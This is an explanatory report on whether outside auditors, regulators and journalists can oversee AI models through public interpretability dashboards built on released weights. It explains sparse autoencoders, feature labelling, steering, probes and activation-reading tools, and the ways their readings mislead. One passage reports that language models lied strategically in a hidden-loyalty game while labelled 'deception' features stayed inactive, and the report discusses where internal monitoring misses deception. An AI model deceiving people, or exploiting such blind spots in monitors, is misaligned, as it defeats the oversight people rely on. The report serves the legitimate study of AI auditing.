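# Can External Auditors Oversee AI Models Using Only Interpretability Dashboards Built on Released Weights?

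## What the dashboards are and what an audit has to establish

An interpretability dashboard is a website that displays parts of an AI model's internal computation in a form people can read without writing code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of a model, including why it produced a particular output. Researchers built the dashboards mainly for one another, but anyone with a browser can open them. Some toolmakers also have auditing in mind. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind hoped that researchers would use its new tools to "better audit and debug AI agents". The question is whether someone outside an AI company could check the company's model using only these dashboards.

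The best-known dashboard site is Neuronpedia, created by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin and funded by Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and several others. It covers about 40 models, from the small, older GPT-2 to recent releases by Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. All of them have released weights, which means the developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model so that others can run it. Claude and Gemini are not on the list because their developers keep the weights private.

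Suppose a journalist wants to report that Gemma 3 27B, a chat model that Google has released, deceives people, based on Neuronpedia's page for the model's feature 15809. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that researchers take to stand for one concept, and this one is labeled "deception, lying, dishonesty". The page lists the words that the feature makes the model more likely to write. The words are "deception", "deceiving", "lying" and "deceit", along with words for lies and falsehood in Hindi, Chinese and Bengali. The page also shows that the feature is active on 0.135% of tokens (words or fragments of words), or about one in 740.

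Bengio and colleagues use "deception" to mean systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. That definition concerns what a model does to people, whereas the page is evidence only of an internal pattern associated with the vocabulary of deceit. Any model that can summarise a crime novel or explain perjury probably needs such a pattern. Google DeepMind illustrates its own tools with a feature for online scams, which is active on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince", but this does not show that Gemma runs scams.

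For the story to be accurate, several other things would have to be true. The label would have to describe what the feature responds to in general, not only in the examples that suggested it. The feature would have to be active when Gemma tells a user something false, not just when lying is the topic. The falsehood would have to serve some purpose, since models also make mistakes. The copy of Gemma behind the web page would have to behave like the one in whatever product the readers use. And such falsehoods would have to occur often enough in ordinary use to be worth reporting.

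There is some evidence that the link between label and conduct fails in practice. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted a party game of hidden loyalties so that a language model, playing the secret leader, is asked directly about its allegiance and does best by lying. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive through most of the lies. The one relevant feature that activated reliably had a label about secrecy in interactions. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, and some models played only two games, so this is weak support for any general rule. It does show how the journalist could make the opposite mistake, by taking an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that the model is honest.

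Neuronpedia displays a feature of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the label "will not lie". The words it favours are mostly forms of "say" and "admit". That page would not justify reporting that Meta's model is honest, and the "deception" page deserves the same scepticism, even though it is more newsworthy.

### Weights, tokens, layers and activations

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined by connections. The weights are the strengths of those connections, and Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion of them. Nobody writes them by hand; training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's mistakes. Once training ends, they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Publishing the weights amounts to publishing the model, though not the data or methods that produced it.

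To answer a question, the model splits the text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. Bengio and colleagues give the example of image models, where early layers detect edges and simple shapes and deeper ones combine these into faces or objects. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, a vector called the activation. A ten-token question passing through a 50-layer model produces 500 of these vectors, each typically thousands of numbers long. The weights are the same for every user and question, but the activations are computed anew each time, so a page about a feature summarizes how the model reacted to one particular body of text.

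Nobody can read the vectors directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that each vector mixes many concepts and that individual units in the network respond to unrelated things. The usual remedy is a second, smaller network, most often a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features. Researchers do not tell this network which features to look for, so they work out what a feature might mean afterwards by reading passages on which it is active. One of Google DeepMind's examples is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and the team concluded that it was "apparently" related to idioms.

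Much of that reading has already been done on a dashboard. According to Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, each page shows the passages on which a feature was most active, the words it promotes and suppresses, some statistics, and often an explanation written by another language model. Visitors can also type in new text to see whether the feature responds. Elsewhere on the site, they can add a feature to the model's activations and watch the output change, which researchers call steering, or trace a chain of features from question to answer.

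A newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong, 2026), turns activations into sentences. Its public demonstration has a ready-made scenario called "Detect Deception", next to a warning that the method can produce unexpected or incorrect explanations. A journalist in a hurry would find this page more tempting than the first one because its output already looks like testimony.

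### Four kinds of access

How much an outsider can find out depends on what they can access. The standard terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added outside-the-box access. The right-hand column below applies each kind of access to the journalist's claim.

| Access | What the outsider can use | A way to test "the model deceives" |
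|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of their choice, and the outputs | Ask questions with known answers where a lie would pay, and count the false replies |
| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Watch those internals while the model gives true and false replies |
| White-box | The weights, all activations and the gradients (how the output would shift with each small internal change), plus freedom to fine-tune, that is, train further | Search systematically for inputs that trigger lies, or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant habits |
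| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, staff testimony | Read the developer's own deception tests, including unpublished ones |

Sources draw the line between grey-box and white-box access slightly differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists a form of fine-tuning under grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for people with nearly full access to the model. Both count limited access to activations as grey-box.

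A dashboard gives its users grey-box access, but for an unusual reason. The developer of a private model decides how much outsiders may see, whereas anyone with the hardware and skill can have white-box access to a released model today. Dashboard users have less access because they rely on a web page that shows part of what someone else found through white-box work. Casper and colleagues say this sort of interpretability research can't be done with grey-box access, since it needs weights and activations in bulk. Dashboard users can therefore see some of the results but can't redo the research from the dashboard alone.

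So what a visitor sees depends on other people's choices, including which models and layers to cover. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B in its *fall update*, the pages covered only layer 50, using a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. For Gemma 2 27B, they covered three layers. Other people also chose the text used to compute the statistics, which was real chats for the "will not lie" page and a general text collection for a page about a smaller Gemma model. That second page shows labels from three language models for one feature. All three labels are about deceiving, although seven of the ten words the feature most promotes are forms of "trick". If the visitor had chosen different text, or asked the labelling model a different question, they might have concluded that the feature was about conjuring.

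Google DeepMind built both Gemma 3 and the tools for looking inside it. There is no sign of bad faith in this, and the company trained tools on every layer and gave them away, which is far more than most developers have done. Still, an auditor would normally want to choose the tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of validating an approach the company has preselected. The box for typing in new text gives back some of that freedom by letting visitors choose the test cases. It gives no outside-the-box access to the training data, the internal test results or the people who worked on the model.

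### An auditor, a regulator and a journalist

External auditors, regulators and journalists might all want to use a dashboard, but their powers differ a great deal. An external auditor tests a claim, usually under a contract that sets the scope and the access. If the access is too limited, the auditor can ask for more or decline to sign. A regulator can compel answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point to the data protection authorities of EU member states, which have broad authority to test whether companies comply with the law. A journalist has only public information and what people are willing to say.

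Cen and Alur classify auditors by whether the audited company employs them, so regulators, journalists and non-profits all count as third parties. For judging dashboards, an auditor's power to demand more access matters more than who pays. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access each group typically has: grey-box for trusted third-party auditors, grey- or white-box for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers and civil society. A dashboard therefore gives journalists more access than they would otherwise have, which is only the chat window. For regulators it mostly offers less than they typically have, though it may suggest what to ask for. An auditor who relied on it alone would give up access that a contract could probably secure.

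### A standard for meaningful oversight

Overseeing a model takes more than looking inside it. In this report, oversight is meaningful if it lets an outsider confirm or refute a specific claim about a system in use, notice what the developer has not disclosed, and support a conclusion that others can check.

An auditor could test the claim that "the airline's assistant misstates the refund rules in more than one conversation in a hundred, and always in the airline's favour", but "the model deceives" is too vague to confirm or refute. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption, decides beforehand how much evidence would overturn it, and accepts a known risk of error. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption bears the burden of proof, much as in court. The journalist's page has nothing that could serve as the presumption.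 No one has established what rate of activity in a "deception" feature would be normal for an honest model, so there is no basis for calling 0.135% high or low.

The words "in use" also matter, because people use models as part of larger systems. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A filter in the system may block a false answer from the model, and badly written instructions may cause a false answer that the bare model would not have given.

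Noticing what is missing is harder, because a display of selected results does not list the results left out. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose grading audits by the confidence each can support. Their proposals are mainly for models with private weights, and they note that only some of the argument applies to released ones. The point about withheld findings does seem to apply, since Google can publish every weight in Gemma and still keep its internal test reports private.

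Dashboard findings are fairly easy for others to check. Every page has its own link, the data can be downloaded, and readers can repeat a test by entering the same sentence. Few confidential audits allow this kind of checking. However, the pages change. The Neuronpedia update that added Llama 3.3 70B also replaced many Gemma labels with ones from a new labelling method, so a reporter who quotes a label should save a copy.

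This is a demanding standard, but it does not require full access to everything. If it did, dashboards would fail by definition. Cen and Alur themselves think that full access to a developer's entire training process is often unnecessary. What counts is whether the evidence can bear the particular conclusion, and for a dashboard that comes down to four questions:

- Is the reading faithful, in that the feature and its label match something the model really computes and uses?
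- Is it the right model, the same one that runs inside the system people are worried about?
- Does the reader infer correctly from what is on the screen?
- Does the finding answer the question the audit set out to settle?

A dashboard can pass on some of these and fail on others. An auditor could read Gemma 3 27B without error and still learn little about a company's assistant that runs on a retrained copy. Even with the right model, a faithful tool and no mistakes in reading it, the auditor might learn only that the model has a concept of lying, when the audit was supposed to find out whether it lies to customers.

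## How a dashboard page is computed

What the sparse autoencoder (SAE) behind a typical feature page does fits in two lines. Write x for one token's activation at one layer. The SAE converts x into a list of feature values, f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are grids of numbers, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and the values in all four come from training. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each entry of f belongs to one feature, which is active on this token if its entry is above zero. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction, which the feature adds to the rebuilt activation x′.

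The list f is normally much longer than x. One SAE for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to its settings on Neuronpedia, has 32,768 features, eight for every number in the activation. With that much room, an SAE could rebuild x very well by switching on thousands of features at once, but nobody could read the result. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

L = |x − x′|² + β(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

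A larger β means fewer active features and a worse copy of x. The formula does not reward features for matching human concepts. Many do seem to match one, but Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the usual explanation for this as "still largely an intuition" outside toy models.

An SAE's features also depend on the text used to train it. Goodfire trained its SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3 8B, using a large collection of real chats. When the company used web text instead, the features were interesting but worked less well in chat. Goodfire suspects this is because many influential features are active on the special tokens that structure a chat, which web text lacks. By the same logic, an SAE trained without the kind of text in which a model misbehaves may have no feature for that misbehaviour.

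### A small example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the SAE has one feature for each. The first feature stands for refunds and the second for saying something untrue. The SAE sets any value under 1.5 to zero and leaves other values unchanged, so f = (3, 0) and the rebuilt activation is also (3, 0). The squared length of the original activation is 3² + 1² = 10, and the SAE has lost 1 of that, or 10%.

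A visitor who looks up this token sees the refunds feature with a value of 3 and no activity for the untruth feature. The model's later layers, however, receive the full activation, (3, 1), rather than the SAE's copy, and the 1 may be enough to change the answer. The copy keeps 90% of the activation but omits the only part an auditor cares about, so an inactive feature on a page doesn't prove that the concept is absent from the model's activation.

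A feature can also be missing because the SAE covers the wrong layer. Neuronpedia's site guide, *Sparse Autoencoder*, explains that each SAE covers only one. Goodfire suspects that models spread some concepts over several layers, so an SAE on one layer would capture only part of such a concept.

The example uses the rule from a variant called JumpReLU, which zeroes small values and leaves large ones unchanged. With the plain ReLU above, the simplest way to zero the 1 is to subtract 1.5 from both values, which also reduces the 3 to 1.5. If the decoder copies the values unchanged, the loss then rises from 10% to 32.5%. Gated SAEs avoid this shrinkage by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest values for each token, while BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number across many tokens. Matryoshka SAEs nest small sets of features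 inside larger ones.

Neuronpedia hosts examples of all these variants. Goodfire used the plain version in 2024 partly because TopK and JumpReLU seemed to produce some features that were active very often. So the share of tokens on which a feature is active, such as the 0.135% on Gemma's "deception" page, depends on the SAE's design as well as on the model.

### How the examples and labels get there

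To fill in a page, the publisher runs text through the model and the SAE, records where each feature is active, and keeps the passages where it is most active. For one feature of Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. The feature is active on 0.005% of them, or about 6,000. The Llama 3.1 8B page uses only 3.1 million tokens, so a behavior that appears once in ten million tokens would probably not show up there.

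The words a feature promotes come from a different calculation, which needs no text. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a grid of numbers, called the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The publisher multiplies the feature's direction by the same matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

A language model then writes the label. The method behind the Gemma page, described in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, shows the model 24 tokens around the point where the feature is most active. Goodfire instead collected passages spanning weak to strong activation and asked Claude what they had in common. This often worked, but Claude did poorly on many of the most influential features because they are active on punctuation and special tokens. It tended to describe the token instead of the information about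 the context that the feature was storing.

A feature's label depends heavily on the instructions given to the labelling model. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), Neuronpedia's founder describes a feature that an older method had labelled "citation numbers". In every sampled passage, the token after the feature's peak activation was an 8. A new method that showed the labelling model those following tokens produced the label "say 8", which describes the same feature by what the model under study is about to write rather than what it has just read.

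Changing the labelling model can also change a feature's label. For one GPT-2 feature, Neuronpedia displays a label about "the act of searching or looking for something" and another about the word "search" and its variations. The difference is small, but a visitor would get opposite answers from the two labels about whether the feature responds to "hunting for my keys". Neither label mentions that the feature strongly promotes "frantically", "diligently" and "unsuccessfully".

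Another model may then score the label. Goodfire gave a judge model the label and two passages, only one of which activated the feature, and counted how often the judge picked the right one. It also ran a harder test with three wrong passages, taken from features with similar labels. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes a scoring method from the research group EleutherAI, in which a model sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens should activate the feature.

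In simulation, an older approach, a model predicts a feature's activation on every token from its label, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. A label that is too broad can still score well, such as "the word stop" for a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds intervention scoring, which checks whether a label explains how the output changes when researchers alter the feature.

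All this has become cheap. EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But the Gemma page shows the notice "No Scores", so a visitor gets no estimate of how good the label is.

### Other ways to read an activation

SAEs are only one of the available methods. The simplest is the logit lens, which takes an activation from partway through the model and multiplies it directly by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. The result is a ranked list of words the model would be likely to write if it stopped there. Lists from early layers are hard to interpret because the model does not yet store information in the format that the last layer uses.

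*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, corrects for this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation shifts the final layer's output, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix, J, that translates the layer's activations into the format of the last one:

lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(J x))

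W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Neuronpedia's example, an Alibaba model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens shows "spiders" at the top of the list while the model computes its answer. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and readings from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise.

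Finding a concept in an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. If the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and an activation taken from a sentence about the Colosseum changes the answer to "Rome", then that activation carries the location. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* does not list general patching among its tools. The closest tool is a function of the Jacobian lens that swaps one concept for another. A visitor could use it to replace the spider with an ant and see whether the answer drops to six.

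Steering adds a direction d, multiplied by a chosen strength a, to the activation x, giving x + a·d. In the two-number example, steering towards untruth with a strength of 2 turns (3, 1) into (3, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 3). A negative strength moves the activation in the opposite direction. Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains how the site shows the ordinary and steered replies side by side.

Goodfire's demo steered the model by changing a feature's value and then adding back whatever the SAE had failed to capture. If a user set the refunds feature to zero, the model would continue with (0, 1), and the untruth would remain. Goodfire found that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour usually required changing one feature, but suppressing it often required changing several, because SAEs often contain near-duplicates.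 An auditor who turns off a "deception" feature and sees no change has therefore learned little about whether the model relies on that concept.

A projection score measures how far an activation already points in some direction v:

s = (x·v)/|v|²

For x = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If v were twice as long, the score would halve, so a score is meaningful only when compared with others for the same v. One such direction is the Assistant Axis, which is associated with a chatbot's usual helpful character. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) presents a demo that lets visitors watch Llama 3.3 70B drift away from that character and compare it with a version whose score the software keeps within a limit.

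Attribution graphs are meant to show a chain of steps. They mostly rely on transcoders, which are related to SAEs and predict the output of part of the model from its input. The graph's nodes are input tokens, features and possible output tokens, and its edges estimate how much each node contributed to the next. In a standard example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows features for Texas leading to "Austin". When the tool launched in June 2025, Lin reported that it could produce a graph for a visitor's own prompt in a few seconds, but only for the small Gemma 2 2B. The site has since added other models. The software prunes weak connections to make the graph readable and marks what the transcoders did not capture as error.

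The newest methods produce sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model was playing Taboo, trying to make the user guess the word "tree" without using it, and the oracle's answers identified both the game and the word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that, in which case an auditor would learn nothing they couldn't get from a transcript.

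A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor closely match the original activation. The idea is the same as in an SAE, but a few paragraphs of English replace the list f.

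The finished versions recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations (how much they differ from their average). The training goal does not require a description to be true, or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. The verbalizer can still invent details, which is why the public demonstration carries a warning.

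### What visitors can choose

Without writing code, a visitor to Neuronpedia can do more than test one feature on new text:

- Find out which features respond most to a text of their own.
- Search more than 50 million features by label.
- Steer any model that the site runs live, with the site's features or with a direction of their own.
- Generate an attribution graph for their own prompt.
- Read activations as English, for a few of the site's models.
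- Ask a language model for a new label, or write one.

Search results need careful interpretation. In an example from Neuronpedia's guide, a user searches with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user narrows the search to the title, the first result is a feature that is active on "Great".

People who can write a little code can run the same functions through an API (an interface for programs) and download much of the data in bulk. Steering is limited to 240 requests an hour, and each request returns an ordinary reply as well as a steered one. If a model gives false refund advice in about 1% of conversations, an auditor would need about 1,500 conversations to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point, which would take a little over six hours.

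Reading those replies with a natural language autoencoder would be much slower. As of May 2026, Neuronpedia's default limit was 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, reading all the replies would take six and a half days if they averaged 200 tokens. An auditor would have to ask for a higher limit, which Neuronpedia gives researchers at no charge.

Neuronpedia also stores a visitor's searches and steering experiments on its servers so that it can reload a page quickly. Other people can't browse them unless that visitor shares a link. This is harmless for most research, but an auditor working from a whistleblower's confidential examples might not want to type them in.

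### What the publisher has fixed

The settings behind three Neuronpedia pages show how much the publisher has decided before a visitor arrives.

| Feature page | Layer | Features in the SAE | Text behind the examples | Labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no. 1430 | 53 | about 262,000 | Chats, 122 million tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no. 11596 | 22 | 32,768 | General text collection, 3.1 million tokens | GPT-4o mini |
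| GPT-2 Small, no. 9246 | 8 | 24,576 | Web pages, 3.1 million tokens | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini |

Visitors can replace the label and test their own text, but they can't move the SAE to another layer, give it more features or use a different copy of the model. The number of features matters because a larger SAE can split one broad concept into several narrow ones. A small SAE might produce a single page for deception, while a large one might produce separate pages for fraud, bluffing and white lies, and none for deception in general.

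Publishers also decide what to leave out. Before releasing its demo, Goodfire filtered out a significant portion of the features it considered harmful, along with some examples and user inputs. This was sensible for a public chat tool, but an auditor would most want to see the harmful features. Safety researchers could email the company to ask for access to the missing features.

The publisher can also shut down the whole service. In February 2026, Goodfire added a one-line notice to its 2024 announcement: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." The API had let programmers search for features and inspect where they were active in a text. Anyone who had built a monitoring routine on it, or cited a result from it, could no longer repeat the work in the same way.

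Some of that work survived because Goodfire had released it publicly. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released the SAEs used in the API, and Neuronpedia has hosted the 70B SAE since November 2025. The release did not include the Llama 3 8B SAE used in the original demo.

### Running the code yourself

Neuronpedia has reduced this kind of dependence by publishing its own software. In 2025, the site released its code and more than four terabytes of data (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Users can run a private copy on their own hardware with their own models and data. In August 2026, Neuronpedia also published the engine that runs the site's models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that the engine can read and change activations at 34 standard points in a model, and that its developers had checked its output against other tools on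 more than 50 models.

For an auditor with the hardware, this removes most of the restrictions above. They can choose the layer and the text, keep their prompts private, ignore the hourly limits, and save a copy that will still work in five years. They can also load a different version of the model, such as one a company has retrained for its own product, if they can get its weights.

The tools for reading the model are harder to replace. Reading a new layer requires training a new SAE, and an SAE made for the original model may fit a retrained copy badly. Training a natural language autoencoder takes even more compute, because it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model. An auditor who does all this has white-box access and the skills to use it, and the dashboard is then a convenient way to display their own results.

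A developer that keeps its weights secret could also load the model into a private copy of Neuronpedia and give an auditor a login. The auditor could inspect a model that no public dashboard covers, but the developer would have chosen the layers, the text and the labels, and could switch the site off.

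## How faithful the readings are to the model

A visitor to Gemma's "deception, lying, dishonesty" page could conclude that the feature was active on the passages shown, that it responds to deception in general, and that Gemma uses it when deceiving people. Each conclusion needs a different test. Anyone can check the activity by rerunning the passage through the same model and SAE, since the calculation is fixed. To check the label, an auditor needs new passages, including some that use the vocabulary of deceit but contain no deception, and a count of how often the feature is active on the deceptive passages and inactive on the others. To find out whether Gemma uses the feature, an auditor has to change the feature's value while the model is writing, see whether the deception changes too, and check whether changing an unrelated feature has the same effect.

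Researchers rarely dispute the feature activation values. Most of the research examines how features are labeled and used, and the more basic question of whether a feature belongs to the model at all or is partly a by-product of the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Would another SAE have the same feature?

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the "seed", a number the researcher picks that sets the random values training starts from. The seed would hardly matter if training simply uncovered features already in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text and changed only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).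 Two SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs trained on the small model, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

Some of the unshared features look legitimate. One was labeled as responding to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a judge model using that label predicted well where the feature was active, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The nearest match in the second SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Two publishers could therefore build dashboards for the same model, each with convincing pages that the other lacks. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it started every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, so finding a similar feature on two layers of Gemma 2 is weaker confirmation than it seems.

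Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, though most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Their matching rule was looser and their SAEs were fairly small, which probably explains some of the difference.

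Removing the features that rarely reappeared did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity. About 39% of the labels for these features mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for the stable features, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels. A label about a broad idea such as deception is therefore slight evidence that the feature is stable.

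Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs cover much the same region of activation space but divide it up differently, so these features are not just noise. In the two-number example, the activation was (3, 1), with one feature for refunds and one for untruth. Another SAE might use the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead. Its feature values would be about 2.83 and 1.41, which rebuild (3, 1) just as well, but neither feature stands for untruth. The second dashboard would therefore have no page that shows untruth, even though its features together contain that information.

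Researchers can check whether an SAE finds the true features only when they already know what those features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, capturing 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the true features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. SAEs may do better on real activations. If the same pattern holds there, it is a problem for audits, which often look for things a model does rarely.

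### What a good label score means

Paulo and Belrose also scored every label in two of their SAEs. They tested each label by having a judge model use it to distinguish 100 passages on which the feature was active from 100 on which it was not. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. A typical label was informative, but not accurate enough for an auditor to rely on heavily.

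Feature labels can also score well when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the random and original networks, then had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the random and original versions had similar scores. A network with random weights cannot write a sentence, yet the labels for its features passed the usual test. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random code every time it appeared.

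One possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can pick out the word and a label can describe it correctly. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas features in the deeper layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. So if an auditor finds that a "deception" feature is active on passages that describe deceit in quite different words, the feature is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind. The Hindi, Chinese and Bengali words on the Gemma page are encouraging for the same reason.

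Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near random values, for instance by keeping every feature's direction close to a random starting point. The labels for these SAEs' features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of editing facts through the features, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. In two of the three versions, the SAE could still learn when to switch each feature on, so its features weren't meaningless. But if the scores measured what people hoped, these SAEs should have done worse than they did.

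*SAEBench* (2025) is the standard collection of such tests, and Neuronpedia hosts a browser for its results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures and advises against using two. Both test what happens when researchers switch off the features tied to a concept, and at some settings both gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs were trained. The most reliable measure used small classifiers on 113 datasets.

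Label scoring was fairly steady, varying by about 0.5% between repeated runs on one SAE, but it could not clearly distinguish four similar SAEs. Chanin could not check it against known answers because the artificial activations in the audit had no text to label. All these scores describe a whole SAE, so a visitor can't use them to tell whether the page for feature 15809 is reliable.

### Labelled features against simple probes

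Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested a situation closer to the journalist's. They took 500 labels from Neuronpedia's lists for Gemma 2 and had a language model write passages expressing each concept, along with passages that used related words in a different sense. Then they checked whether each labelled feature was more active on the passages that expressed its concept.

The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, the researchers pushed the model towards the concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge model then gave each reply a combined score from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The figures are averages over two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models.

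| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The feature with the matching label got the order right only about 70% of the time. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose the best feature from examples, the score rose to 0.917. So the SAEs usually contained a good detector for the concept, but under a different label, and an auditor searching by label would often have found the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues partly attribute this to Neuronpedia's labels, which often described single tokens and missed more abstract ideas. Newer labelling methods may do better.

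The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, needed only 144 examples per concept to beat the best feature. Counting words did nearly as well, which suggests that the passages were not very hard to sort. A probe is probably the better tool for an auditor who already knows what to look for, but training one requires the model's activations and a set of reliable examples, and a feature page doesn't supply either.

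### Whether the model uses the feature

How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered the model. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, and choosing an SAE feature that detected the concept better did not improve steering. Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than steering with any SAE feature.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this underestimated SAEs. They matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only features with a strong influence on the model's output. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, though still not as well as prompting. This improvement shows what good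 features can do, but the researchers kept only the 50 best matches, so it may not extend to a feature whose page is chosen at random.

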